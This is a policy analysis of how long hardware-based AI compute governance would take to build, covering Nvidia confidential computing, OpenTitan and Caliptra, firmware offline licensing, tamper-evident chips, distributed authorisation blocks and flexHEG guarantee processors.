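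Nvidia launched the Rubin platform in January 2026, extending confidential computing from a single server to a whole rack, and expected its partners to offer the platform in the second half of the year (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). By the middle of the year, production was ramping up and on course for an autumn launch, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. Rubin systems became generally available on Amazon's cloud on 1 December (Buck, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, 2026).

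Nvidia now describes the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 processors as one protected domain with encrypted connections. Customers may have to wait a long time to use that mode on the racks they buy or rent, as H100 owners did for the protected mode on their chips.

A training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks, so an auditor of frontier training would have to trust the traffic between racks as well as inside each one. In Nvidia's August 2025 release, confidential computing did not work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly and which large clusters use to move data between servers. Petrie and Aarne had expected Nvidia to need a change here anyway to make confidential computing run efficiently across servers. If Nvidia's own customers want protected training across many racks, Nvidia may add support for it without regulators asking.

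### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a root of trust, a small chip that checks the first code a device runs. Every later security check depends on it. Google had used other companies' roots of trust since 2009 and decided by 2014 that it needed its own, because it could not fully inspect the ones it bought. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), Google began OpenTitan from scratch in 2018 with partners that included the chip maker Nuvoton and the disk maker Seagate. They launched the project publicly in 2019.

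EP&T Magazine's *First open-source silicon project reaches commercial availability* (February 2024) reported that the partners had validated chips in hand. Google later called these chips engineering samples. Nuvoton began making the production version in early 2025, with larger volumes due that spring. Google expected to put it in Chromebooks by the end of 2025 and in data centres shortly afterwards. In March 2026 Google announced that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale, and by then it expected the data-centre version later that year.

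OpenTitan took six years to reach validated samples, seven to reach production chips and eight to reach a product that people could buy. The chip is far smaller and simpler than an accelerator. Much of the time was spent on work that a second project would not have to repeat, such as figuring out how several companies could design a commercial chip in public. Google has already started on a second generation, and its schedule will be a better guide to how long an open security chip takes once the methods exist.

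Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that designers build into a larger chip, reuses some of that work. Its backers announced it in October 2022. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* described plans to put it in every data-centre chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia. It has no single date for first silicon because each company adds it to its own designs when their schedules allow, and the plan is complete only when all four have done so. In March 2026 engineers were still adapting parts of OpenTitan for it.

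| Feature | Announced | First silicon | General availability | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia confidential computing | March 2022 | In production by March 2022 | April 2024 for one GPU, April 2025 for eight | Supported on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin by December 2026, but owners choose whether to turn it on |
| OpenTitan | 2019, a year after work began | Validated samples by February 2024 | Production chips in 2025 | In Chromebooks by March 2026, with Google's data centres due later that year |
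| Caliptra | October 2022 | Differs by chip maker | Differs by chip maker | Planned for data-centre chips from four large companies |

### How far these cases carry over

The announcement dates understate how long Nvidia took, because the company did not announce confidential computing until the silicon existed. If Hopper took the reported three years from design to rollout, work on it began around late 2019. From that start, the single-GPU mode took about four and a half years to become generally available, and the eight-GPU mode about five and a half. These totals assume the three-year figure, so they are not independent evidence for it. The year and a half between the sale of the chip and the general release of the software does not depend on that figure and is more useful for forecasting. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware does not separately allow for such a gap.

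In other ways the three features were easier to develop than a governance feature would be, because their makers wanted them. Google was protecting its own laptops and servers, and Nvidia was selling to companies that worried about their data and models. Nvidia's customers for confidential computing include Apple, which is to run some of its AI services on protected Nvidia GPUs. Without that demand, a chip maker would have less reason to give a security block space on the chip or to fix the last software bugs. A law could set a deadline, but it would not make engineers at competing firms more eager to meet it.

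The designs are also meant for a different opponent. Confidential computing protects against the owner of the hardware in one sense, since it stops a cloud company from reading its customers' data. But the cloud company sells this protection as a service and gains nothing by breaking it, and the feature can be left off. Nvidia also offers a version in which an AI developer runs and checks the protected machines itself. This is useful against a dishonest data-centre operator, but in a treaty the developer may be the party that inspectors want to check.

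OpenTitan differs even more. One of its selling points is that a new owner can take full control of the chip and decide when to update it, without another company's signature. Under many governance proposals, an owner must not be able to change the rules unless a regulator or treaty partner agrees. Engineers could build such a chip from similar components, but they would have to redesign how it determines who is in control, and then test it against hostile owners.

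These three projects are also a biased sample, because features that a chip maker drops before tape-out leave no public record. A forecaster who averages only documented projects will underestimate both the typical delay and the chance that a feature never ships.

However, Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips already ship with a private key in silicon and can sign statements with it, and Nvidia runs a service that checks those statements. A governance feature that needs only these parts can skip tape-out and start on chips that customers already own.

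## Changes delivered by software and firmware updates

A chip's circuits can't be changed after it leaves the factory, but much of its behaviour depends on code that its owner or maker can replace. The owner controls the software, including the operating system, the drivers and the programs that send work to the accelerator. The maker controls the firmware, because secure boot rejects any version the maker hasn't signed. A regulator who wants new firmware therefore needs the maker's help.

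Software is good at producing evidence. Petrie and Aarne describe work at two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that aims to create a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the server's processor and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. But a developer can run jobs without the software, so an auditor who trusts the record of one job still can't tell whether others went unrecorded.

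Location checks can also run in software, because the chip already has a key and the software only relays messages between the chip and the landmark servers. IAPS considered this feasible in the near future, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. An owner can uninstall the software, but the chip then stops responding, which gives an inspector a reason to visit.

Firmware can go further and stop a chip from working. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores besides those that do the main computation. Some of these make up the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The network card and other nearby components also have their own firmware, often from other manufacturers. It is unclear how much governance work these processors could do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists a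 research task to find out whether a firmware update alone could let any of them serve as a guarantee processor, which is a much larger job than checking a licence.

### Offline licensing through firmware

CNAS and RAND both proposed offline licensing, an operating licence that works without an internet connection because the owner can copy it to the chip as a file. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version that a chipmaker could send to chips already in use.

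Each licence is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip is in use. The design only turns chips on or off, so it needs no information about what they are computing.

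The chip stores its own identity and the highest licence number it has accepted. Its firmware contains the regulator's public key, which the maker's signature protects from changes. The metering is similar to the mechanism that O'Gara and colleagues break down. The chip checks its memory for a valid, unused licence after each secure boot and whenever the allowance runs out. If it finds none, it reports an error and does not compute.

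To renew licences, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip identities, by email or through a web portal. The regulator can also ask who is using the chips, where and for what. It then signs new licences, which the chip maker's servers can distribute. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this with the software route, so that the regulator would renew licences only for owners whose training records had satisfied an auditor.

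An owner can load several licences at once to avoid interruptions, but a large stockpile could keep a chip running long after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing it more.

The design relies on three security functions. Firmware verification stops the chip's owner from installing a version with the licence check removed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an old version that has a genuine signature but no licence check. It works by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. The chip also needs memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, or the owner could erase the record of a used licence and load that licence again.

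Petrie inferred from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has all three functions. The brief mentions firmware verification and rollback protection, and rollback protection implies some protected memory. This memory probably consists of fuses that the chip can blow only once. Petrie did not know how much of it was free, but guessed that tens or hundreds of bits might be unused.

If each licence uses up one bit, 50 spare bits would cover monthly licences for about four years. But the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so each shutdown also uses up a licence. A chip that powered off twice a month would run out of bits in about two years. Longer licences would use fewer bits, but they would also let a smuggled chip work for longer.

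A chip without enough protected memory could instead generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. It would not need to keep a record of old licences, because an old signature would not match a new request. The owner would need a reply from the regulator after every shutdown, so a power cut at a large data centre could produce thousands of requests at once.

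### Estimates of the time needed

Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. He thought that in the best case the firmware could reach both new chips and chips already sold within 12 months. He cautioned that development time is hard to estimate without design details that chip makers do not publish.

The three- and six-month figures cover development only, starting when a maker's engineers begin work. The 12-month figure ran from the paper's publication in April 2024, so meeting it required a maker to start almost immediately. That left about six months for review, release and installation. The forecast remains untested because it depended on a maker taking up the idea, and in December 2025 Nvidia was still saying that its GPUs had no kill switches.

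Petrie compares the work to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. He expects licensing to be simpler because a licence check doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of workload, as a mining limit does. He doesn't say how long the mining limits took to develop, so the comparison is evidence that Nvidia could write the code, but not of how long that would take.

CNAS made a similar suggestion a few months before Petrie. It proposed that, in the short term, firmware updates could put early operating licences on exported chips and tie them to the terms of the export licence. It saw this as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips and then stronger hardware would follow. CNAS put no date on the firmware stage, but it expected the development and deployment of all its proposed mechanisms together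 to take "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case". Petrie drew on the CNAS report and thanked one of its authors for advice, so the two sources are not independent.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate of one to three years for firmware licences on current chips. It focuses mainly on governments that put substantial effort into cheating, and rates the licences as very unlikely to be secure against them. It suggests adding security cameras or other tamper-evident measures, which would require access to the data centre.

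Different assumptions about the attacker also help explain why estimates for ping-based location checks differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates two to four years, partly because it is unclear whether current chips can protect their keys from a physical attack. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists the same method among measures that would take about one year. That paper covers export enforcement, where a check that a determined smuggler could beat can still be useful if it makes smuggling more expensive.

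In May 2025, AI Frontiers quoted Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, on how hard it would be for Nvidia to add location verification through an update: "I don't think it would be that much work for them to do." Petrie was by then at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and his remark is not independent support for his own proposals. He knows how engineers write firmware, but he had worked at Intel rather than Nvidia, some years earlier, and he didn't estimate how many engineers or months the work would take. His remark is reasonable evidence that the coding would not be a major obstacle, but it is weak evidence about the difficulty of testing or installation.

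Nvidia's statements are stronger evidence, since Nvidia knows its chips and had no obvious reason to make the task look easy. According to AI Frontiers, the company had acknowledged that it could develop a way to send limited data about a chip's location and configuration. It has since released optional software that can verify location.

### The work behind an update

Firmware has to work in every product that contains the chip. Nvidia (2024) lists more than 20 components with their own firmware in the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. The components range from the GPUs to the power supplies, and several come from other manufacturers. Nvidia also ties its releases to particular servers and operating systems. For example, *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists two servers and specific versions of their operating systems.

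Server builders add more combinations to test. Dell's *PowerEdge* notes on GPU firmware cover more than 40 server models, and customers have to search for the right file by GPU model and then find its instructions. A licensing update would need especially careful testing across these machines, because a bug could stop a paying customer's chips. Petrie recommends independent auditors and attack tests by outside researchers because, he argues, a chip maker's priorities are to keep costs low and avoid disrupting its customers. His six-month estimate for a robust version may not include that work.

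Each older chip generation needs its own version of an update and its own tests. Nvidia was still issuing firmware for H100 servers in 2026, more than three years after the chip went on sale, so updates can reach some older chips. But a chipmaker may not offer a new feature on older chips even when their hardware supports it. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, supports Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin, although Hopper chips can sign attestations and do so for confidential computing.

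Once the firmware is ready, owners have to install it. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* tells them to download the files from a support portal and then reset or power-cycle the server. They must stop all GPU activity first. The 2024 guide allows about 90 minutes for the main components of a DGX H100, including about 11 for the GPU tray.

Those times are manageable even for a large fleet. A company with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 such servers, updating 100 servers at a time, could update all the GPU trays in about a day and all the main components in about eight days, not counting restarts. A company in the middle of a long training run would probably finish the run before updating.

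Getting owners to agree to the update is harder. Petrie suggests that makers install the licensing firmware on new chips at the factory, and that governments require it on old ones if they can. If they can't, owners might have to update to keep a warranty or favourable treatment when applying to buy more chips. Honest companies would have good reasons to comply, but someone holding smuggled chips would gain nothing from installing firmware that disables those chips.

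An update therefore works best on chips that still have honest owners but might be smuggled later. The 12-month estimate for chips already sold can only refer to when the update would be available, because nobody can promise that every owner will install it. Attestation could at least show the regulator which chips had the new firmware, so inspectors could focus on the rest. Voluntary uptake can be slow. About a year after introducing Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia counted just over 100,000 GPUs covered by it and announced that it would make the software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

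Some installations will also fail. Nvidia warns that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable. Dell says in another *PowerEdge* note that an update for Nvidia's H100 circuit board may fail when an administrator runs it through Dell's remote management tool. The tool does not list the board when the server is off, so the installer treats the board as missing. Such faults are ordinary and fixable, but someone has to diagnose them and support the affected customers.

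Licensing would make some failures harder to repair. Nvidia's guide includes a procedure for forcing a component back to older firmware. Rollback protection would have to block that procedure from installing any version without the licence check. If a licensing release were faulty, owners might have to leave their chips idle until the maker signed a corrected one.

### Dependence on existing hardware security

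Firmware is faster to deploy than new silicon because it uses existing hardware, but it is also weaker because it cannot add a shield, a tamper sensor or a better place to store keys. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then briefly disturbs the chip's voltage exactly when secure boot checks the signature. On a chip without defences against this, the check can wrongly pass.

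Rollback protection has a similar weakness. Petrie took the H100's rollback protection as a sign that the chip was ready for licensing, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says the protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips might be needed. Both assessments could be right, depending on the attacker. Petrie argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These would be serious obstacles for a smuggling ring, but less so for a government with its own chip engineers.

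Flaws in the code are more dangerous than physical attacks in one respect, because an attacker can use the same flaw on every chip with almost no extra effort. If a signed release contains a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, any chip whose minimum version number still permits that release can run it indefinitely. A corrected release helps only on chips whose owners install it and raise the minimum. A stolen signing key would be worse, because anyone with the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie therefore suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

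Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, regards firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch with some hardware protection. But he worries that a sophisticated attacker could defeat it at a single point, and proposes new chips with thousands of separate licence checks in the silicon.

Firmware licensing would still be useful practice for the move to hardware-based licensing. Petrie's 2024 design uses the same licence format for both, so a regulator could keep its approval process and legal rules when chips with the stronger, hardware-based licensing arrived. He expected hardware-based licensing to be ready for new chips in two to four years, and firmware licensing in one year at best. Chips sold before the hardware version was ready could only ever be licensed through firmware.

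## Tamper protection built into the chip

Firmware can't provide shields, tamper sensors or safer key storage, so these have to be built into new chips. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers in collaboration with IAPS, gives the best-known estimate of how long that would take. It suggests that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security with as little as 18 months of "involved technical effort", though it might take up to 4 years.

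### The security module and its three settings

CNAS proposed putting a security module, a small hardened component, on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. If a regulator requires an operating licence, the module also checks that the chip has a current licence issued for that specific chip. If any check fails, the chip can't operate. Owners would therefore have to install security updates, which they can ordinarily ignore, to keep using the chip.

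Chips in 2024 already had some of these functions, and CNAS expected that adding the missing ones would take moderate effort. It thought the main difficulty would be protecting the module from an owner who can take the chip apart. The protection needed depends on how hard the owner will try to tamper with it, so CNAS considered three settings.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner won't make much effort to defeat the module, and signed firmware provides most of the protection. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner may attack the chip but must avoid being caught. Tamper-evident chips can be enough if inspectors visit occasionally. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner doesn't mind being caught, so the chip has to withstand the attack by itself. CNAS calls this level of protection tamper-proofing.

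Development time rises with each setting. CNAS saw tamper evidence as a "relatively feasible next step" after early firmware licences and left full tamper-proofing to later generations of chips, so the 18-month figure probably refers to tamper evidence. A table in the full report separates minimal from ideal solutions and reportedly allows 4 to 8 years for ideal tamper-proofing. If so, the range of 18 months to 4 years covers only a first usable version, and a chip that a hostile state could not break into would take longer.

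CNAS presents the range as its own estimate, and its summary does not cite a completed project, a survey of engineers or a schedule of tasks to support it. The report also gives no budget, and "involved technical effort" could mean ten engineers or several hundred.

The CNAS range covers the time from when a leading firm begins serious work to when the protection is good enough, which may be well before anyone can buy a chip that has it. Under the earlier assumptions of a three-year design cycle and a new design every year, a self-contained block reaches customers 18 to 30 months after it is ready for designers to adopt. If the CNAS range covers only research and development, the first protected chips would go on sale 3 to 6.5 years after work began. Developing the protection and the chip at the same time would shorten that.

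### Why tamper evidence should come first

Tamper evidence only requires a chip to record an attack, which is easier than detecting the attack and reacting before the attacker finishes. Seals and coatings need no power, but sensors must stay powered even when the chip is in storage or transit, so they usually need a battery.

O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't need a battery. The chip derives its key from tiny physical irregularities in its enclosure each time it starts. Drilling into the enclosure changes the irregularities, so the chip can no longer produce the key or read anything encrypted with it. Accidental damage to the enclosure could also make the key unrecoverable.

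Tamper evidence also requires inspectors, but they don't need to examine every chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that covert adversaries are far cheaper to defend against because random sampling has to catch them only once. Suppose an owner has tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 chips. An inspector who picks 29 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip. If the owner has tampered with only 1,000, the inspector needs about 300 chips for the same chance of catching one, or 600 if the examination misses half of the tampered chips.

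The same essay warns that a failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. An owner can blame a malfunction, and an inspector who treats every fault as cheating will make false accusations. But an inspector who finds an ambiguous mark can take the chip away for closer study, whereas a tamper-responsive chip reacts before anyone can examine it.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Payment terminals and hardware security modules already have tamper protection, but they are small devices that produce little heat. An H100 can draw 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to leave the chip. An enclosure around it must block an attacker's drill while letting out the heat and letting through the fast connections to other chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and connections as obstacles because both have to cross the boundary that the enclosure is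 meant to protect.

An accelerator's computing chips and memory sit on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that connects them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could target these connections. Hardening only the security module would leave them exposed. Engineers could enclose the whole package or encrypt the traffic between its parts, but encryption can slow the chip down.

Maintenance is a further problem because technicians open servers to replace coolers, cables and faulty boards. A seal around a whole board could make each repair look like an attack unless an authorised person did the work and resealed the board. Protection inside the chip's package would avoid most of these problems, but the package has less room for it.

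The protection also has to be extremely reliable. If false alarms disabled 0.1% of chips a year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually. In the fleet that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the same rate would raise the number of GPUs replaced each year by more than a fifth.

Showing that the false-alarm rate is even that low takes time. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1% a year, engineers would need about 3,000 chip-years of operation without a false alarm. They could run 6,000 protected chips for six months, but a single false alarm would extend the test. Little evidence of this kind exists for large accelerators, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

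### Authorisation blocks spread across the chip

In his 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small authorisation blocks across the chip instead of guarding one security module. Each block would control a simple but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data.

Each block's usage allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls and the chip's calculations go wrong. The nonces make old licences useless, as do the random requests in one version of Petrie's firmware design.

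Repetition protects the mechanism because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Briefly disturbing the voltage might defeat one signature check, but it is unlikely to defeat thousands at once, especially if the blocks run their checks at random times. The main design also stores no secret on the chip because it needs only the authoriser's public key, which designers build into the circuit.

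Petrie bases his estimate of the space required on a published circuit that checks signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. With 10,000 blocks, the total is 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors per block is tight. He points out that smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist voltage attacks and to stop secrets leaking through power use. Leakage matters less for Petrie's main design, which holds no secret, but it does matter for the alternative block Petrie suggests as a precaution against quantum computers, which stores a secret key. Detectors for voltage attacks would take space in either version. But even if every block were five times larger, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5% of the transistors, so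 space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The design work is a bigger problem. Petrie calls adding blocks to a chip standard procedure, since modern chips contain many blocks from outside suppliers. That is fair for one block in a reserved space, but thousands of blocks that control essential logic are harder to add because signals still have to arrive on time all over the chip. Designers must also make sure that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks, or an attacker could rewrite the workload to avoid them. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate physical layout and that leading designers would have to do substantial work.

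He gives no budget or schedule, saying only that hardware typically takes years. Under the earlier assumptions, a feature that needs deep changes takes 27 to 39 months to reach customers once it is ready to adopt, if the maker starts a new design every year. A block ready in December 2026 would therefore go on sale between March 2029 and March 2030. But as of April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks.

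Petrie acknowledges that data centre operators might worry about licensing traffic carrying hidden data out of the data centre, especially if they keep their machines off the internet. He estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, but at 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for only about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

### The 2026 engineering assessment

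Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues that most writing on hardware governance does not address whether the mechanisms can be built, what they would cost, how long they would take and which attackers they could withstand. He sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. On-chip metering, hardware off-switches and attestation strong enough for treaties are all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototypes. The ratings are his own judgements, based on published work rather than a formal survey of experts.

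His assessment adds little new evidence on time or money. He takes the development range of 18 months to 4 years from CNAS, along with a further 4 years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread, so his timeline isn't independent support for CNAS's estimate. He gives the total as "6 to 8+ years", although the two figures add up to 5.5 to 8 years. He says he does not address economic costs such as chip area, power use and more complex manufacturing.

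The 4 years allowed for deployment seem long at current growth rates. If the stock of computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, chips with the protection will supply 90% of it about 2.4 years after all new chips have the protection, and 98% after 4 years. If deployment counts as complete at 90%, the total time falls to between 3.9 and 6.4 years. This still assumes that new chips have the protection as soon as development ends.

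Ansari argues that hardware rules are workable only while chip manufacturing remains concentrated. He estimates that this period will end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, the 5.5 to 8 years of work would end between October 2031 and April 2034. The longer timeline would end about two years after his pessimistic date.

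Two papers from 2025 do little to narrow the range. O'Gara and colleagues list cost, lead time and the effect on operations among the open challenges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to saturate the stock of computing power. (It gives 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing hardware.)

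If "saturate" means reaching nine-tenths of computing power, the new chips would take about 2.4 years to reach that share at current growth rates, so the 2-year estimate leaves no time for development. That estimate makes sense only if makers have nearly finished the chips, the stock grows faster, or a smaller share is enough. The 5-year estimate leaves about 2.6 years for development, close to the middle of the CNAS range.

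### Premises behind the CNAS range

CNAS's optimism depends partly on the claim that much of the required functionality already exists. Nvidia's chips do have many of the required functions, but Nvidia designed them with a different attacker in mind. Ansari quotes a RAND finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), by one of the CNAS authors, proposes expanding today's patchwork of attestation tools into a system that covers the whole data centre. The system would link the chips' attestations to tamper-evident cameras and entry records, so an auditor would not have to rely on the chip alone.

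*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, identifies auditability as the biggest problem with today's trusted hardware, because an outside party needs a way to check what is really inside a chip. This matters less for US export enforcement, where the regulator may trust an American manufacturer. A rival government in a treaty probably would not, and might insist on a new design that its own engineers could inspect. Even OpenTitan, a much simpler chip with an open design, took six years to reach validated samples.

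The range also depends on how hard the remaining gaps are to close, especially in physical protection. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, published six months after the CNAS report, described making tamper protection affordable, scalable and compatible with leading accelerators as an outstanding challenge. The engineering problems with heat, connections and false alarms support that view. A development time of 18 months to 4 years is plausible for tamper-evident chips in a country that admits inspectors, but even 4 years looks optimistic for chips that must resist tampering by a state without inspections.

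CNAS assumed that leading firms would do most of the work, perhaps in return for better access to export markets, and that outside laboratories might help with specialised enclosures. Eleven months later, CNAS (2024) was still urging US policymakers to speed up research and development. If a leading firm had begun serious work in January 2024, CNAS's range would have put completion between July 2025 and January 2028. The range starts when a firm begins serious work, so a late start does not prove it wrong, but a calendar estimate also has to include the wait for a firm to commit.

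Finally, the lower figure leaves little time for failed attempts. CNAS recommended attack tests, prizes for finding flaws and a gradual move to more hostile settings, so it clearly expected to find weaknesses. Intel's experience suggests that expectation was right. Intel had deep expertise and a commercial reason to get the design of SGX, its system for isolating sensitive code on its processors, right, but Ansari describes repeated successful attacks on it, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe.

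Attackers can also interfere with a chip before it reaches its owner. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined threats from design through manufacturing and found that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of defence, and engineers would need time to build and test each one. Withers also co-wrote the CNAS report.

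Suppose the first version takes 33 months, the midpoint of the CNAS range, each redesign takes another year, and every version has a 50% chance of passing its attack tests. Failed tests would then add a year on average, and the work would have a one-in-four chance of taking more than four years.

Attackers may also find a flaw after the chips have gone on sale, and new firmware can't repair a weak shield or sensor. O'Gara and colleagues note that the short working life of accelerators limits how long attackers can use such a flaw. Petrie and Aarne's retrofit designs would let makers add or replace some of the protection without waiting for the next chip.

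## Separate guarantee processors and enclosures

Protections built into an accelerator can be introduced only with a new chip, and outsiders can't easily inspect them. The flexHEG proposal moves governance functions to a separate guarantee processor that is simple enough for outsiders to audit, and seals that processor in an enclosure with the accelerator. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the main design papers, which appeared in April 2025 and build on a concept by the researcher David Dalrymple.

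### What the processor does

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor that ideally sits between the accelerator and everything it exchanges data with. The processor can read the data and instructions that pass through, encrypt them, and sign claims about them. Makers of the tamper-responsive enclosure can set it to destroy the accelerator as well as erase the keys. The tamper system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

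One rule might limit the number of operations used to train a model. To apply it, Petrie and Aarne would have each guarantee processor keep a table of every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each one has done. The processor sends its table along with any data, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. The table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they exchange.

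A developer could try to cheat by stopping a run at the limit, taking out the partly trained model and bringing it back disguised as new data. To prevent this, the processor could require an auditor's explanation of incoming data, or proof that the data is at least three months old. Under the three-month rule, with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take about two and a half years.

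Regulators will want to change the rules as AI changes, so the processor accepts updates. It holds the public keys of n approved parties and installs an update only if at least k of them have signed it. Any n − k + 1 parties can therefore block a change. If five states require three signatures, any three can impose a new rule or block one. If two rival states require both signatures, either can veto any update, even a fix for a security flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. An update can also change who signs the next one.

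An owner could still refuse to install an update. For rules that must bind the owner, Petrie and Aarne add an operating licence that specifies the oldest version the processor may run. With three-month licences, an owner can delay a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences speed up changes but make more work for data centres.

States may also fear that others will use the updates to shut down their chips. One safeguard is a minimum set of permitted uses that no update can remove. However, fixing a security flaw in that fallback would require the owner's cooperation.

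### Building it in or adding it later

A guarantee processor built into the accelerator's own chip would be the most secure version. Signals that never leave the chip are hard to tamper with, and because the factory makes both parts together, smugglers can't divert accelerators before the processor is added. Designers could also scatter antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, across the chip so that breaking into it would ruin it. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that this version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier work, and it can't help with chips already sold.

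For a retrofit, they favour the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. All traffic between servers passes through these cards, and modern ones already have programmable processors and encryption hardware. Owners can also replace them, as Amazon has done by putting its own cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

The network card also handles less data than parts closer to the accelerator. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory and 900 with neighbouring GPUs, but only 128 over the link that leads to the network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take work equal to about 11% of the H100's computing power, compared with about 3% for the traffic between GPUs and about 0.5% for the traffic over the link to the network.

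However, the card doesn't monitor what GPUs in the same server or rack send each other over their own links. A job that fits in one 72-GPU rack could mostly escape monitoring, though a frontier training run could not. The card might compensate by reading the accelerator's memory directly, but a skilled owner may be able to fake what it reads. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory.

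Nvidia's newer security features may make it harder for another company's device to monitor the chips. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its chips. This protects customers, but the monitoring device would receive only scrambled data unless the owner shared the keys.

Petrie and Aarne also consider the server-management module, a plug-in board that controls power and start-up. It would be easier to replace because it has little effect on performance, but the accelerator's data doesn't pass through it, so the module's readings would be easier to fake.

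The enclosure can also be a retrofit, and its size involves a similar compromise. It could surround one chip, a server tray, a rack or even a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit each accelerator closely. But they contain more parts that can fail, and repairing those parts would require opening the enclosure, which is safer left sealed.

Avellar and Grunewald cite a fleet in which operators replaced about 0.45% of GPUs a year. At that rate, an enclosure around eight GPUs would have a 10% chance of containing at least one that needed replacing within three years. For a rack of 72, the chance would be 62%, before counting faulty cables, pumps or power supplies. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed rack can keep working after a few failures. They expect this to be easier in Nvidia's racks, where central switches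 connect the GPUs, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

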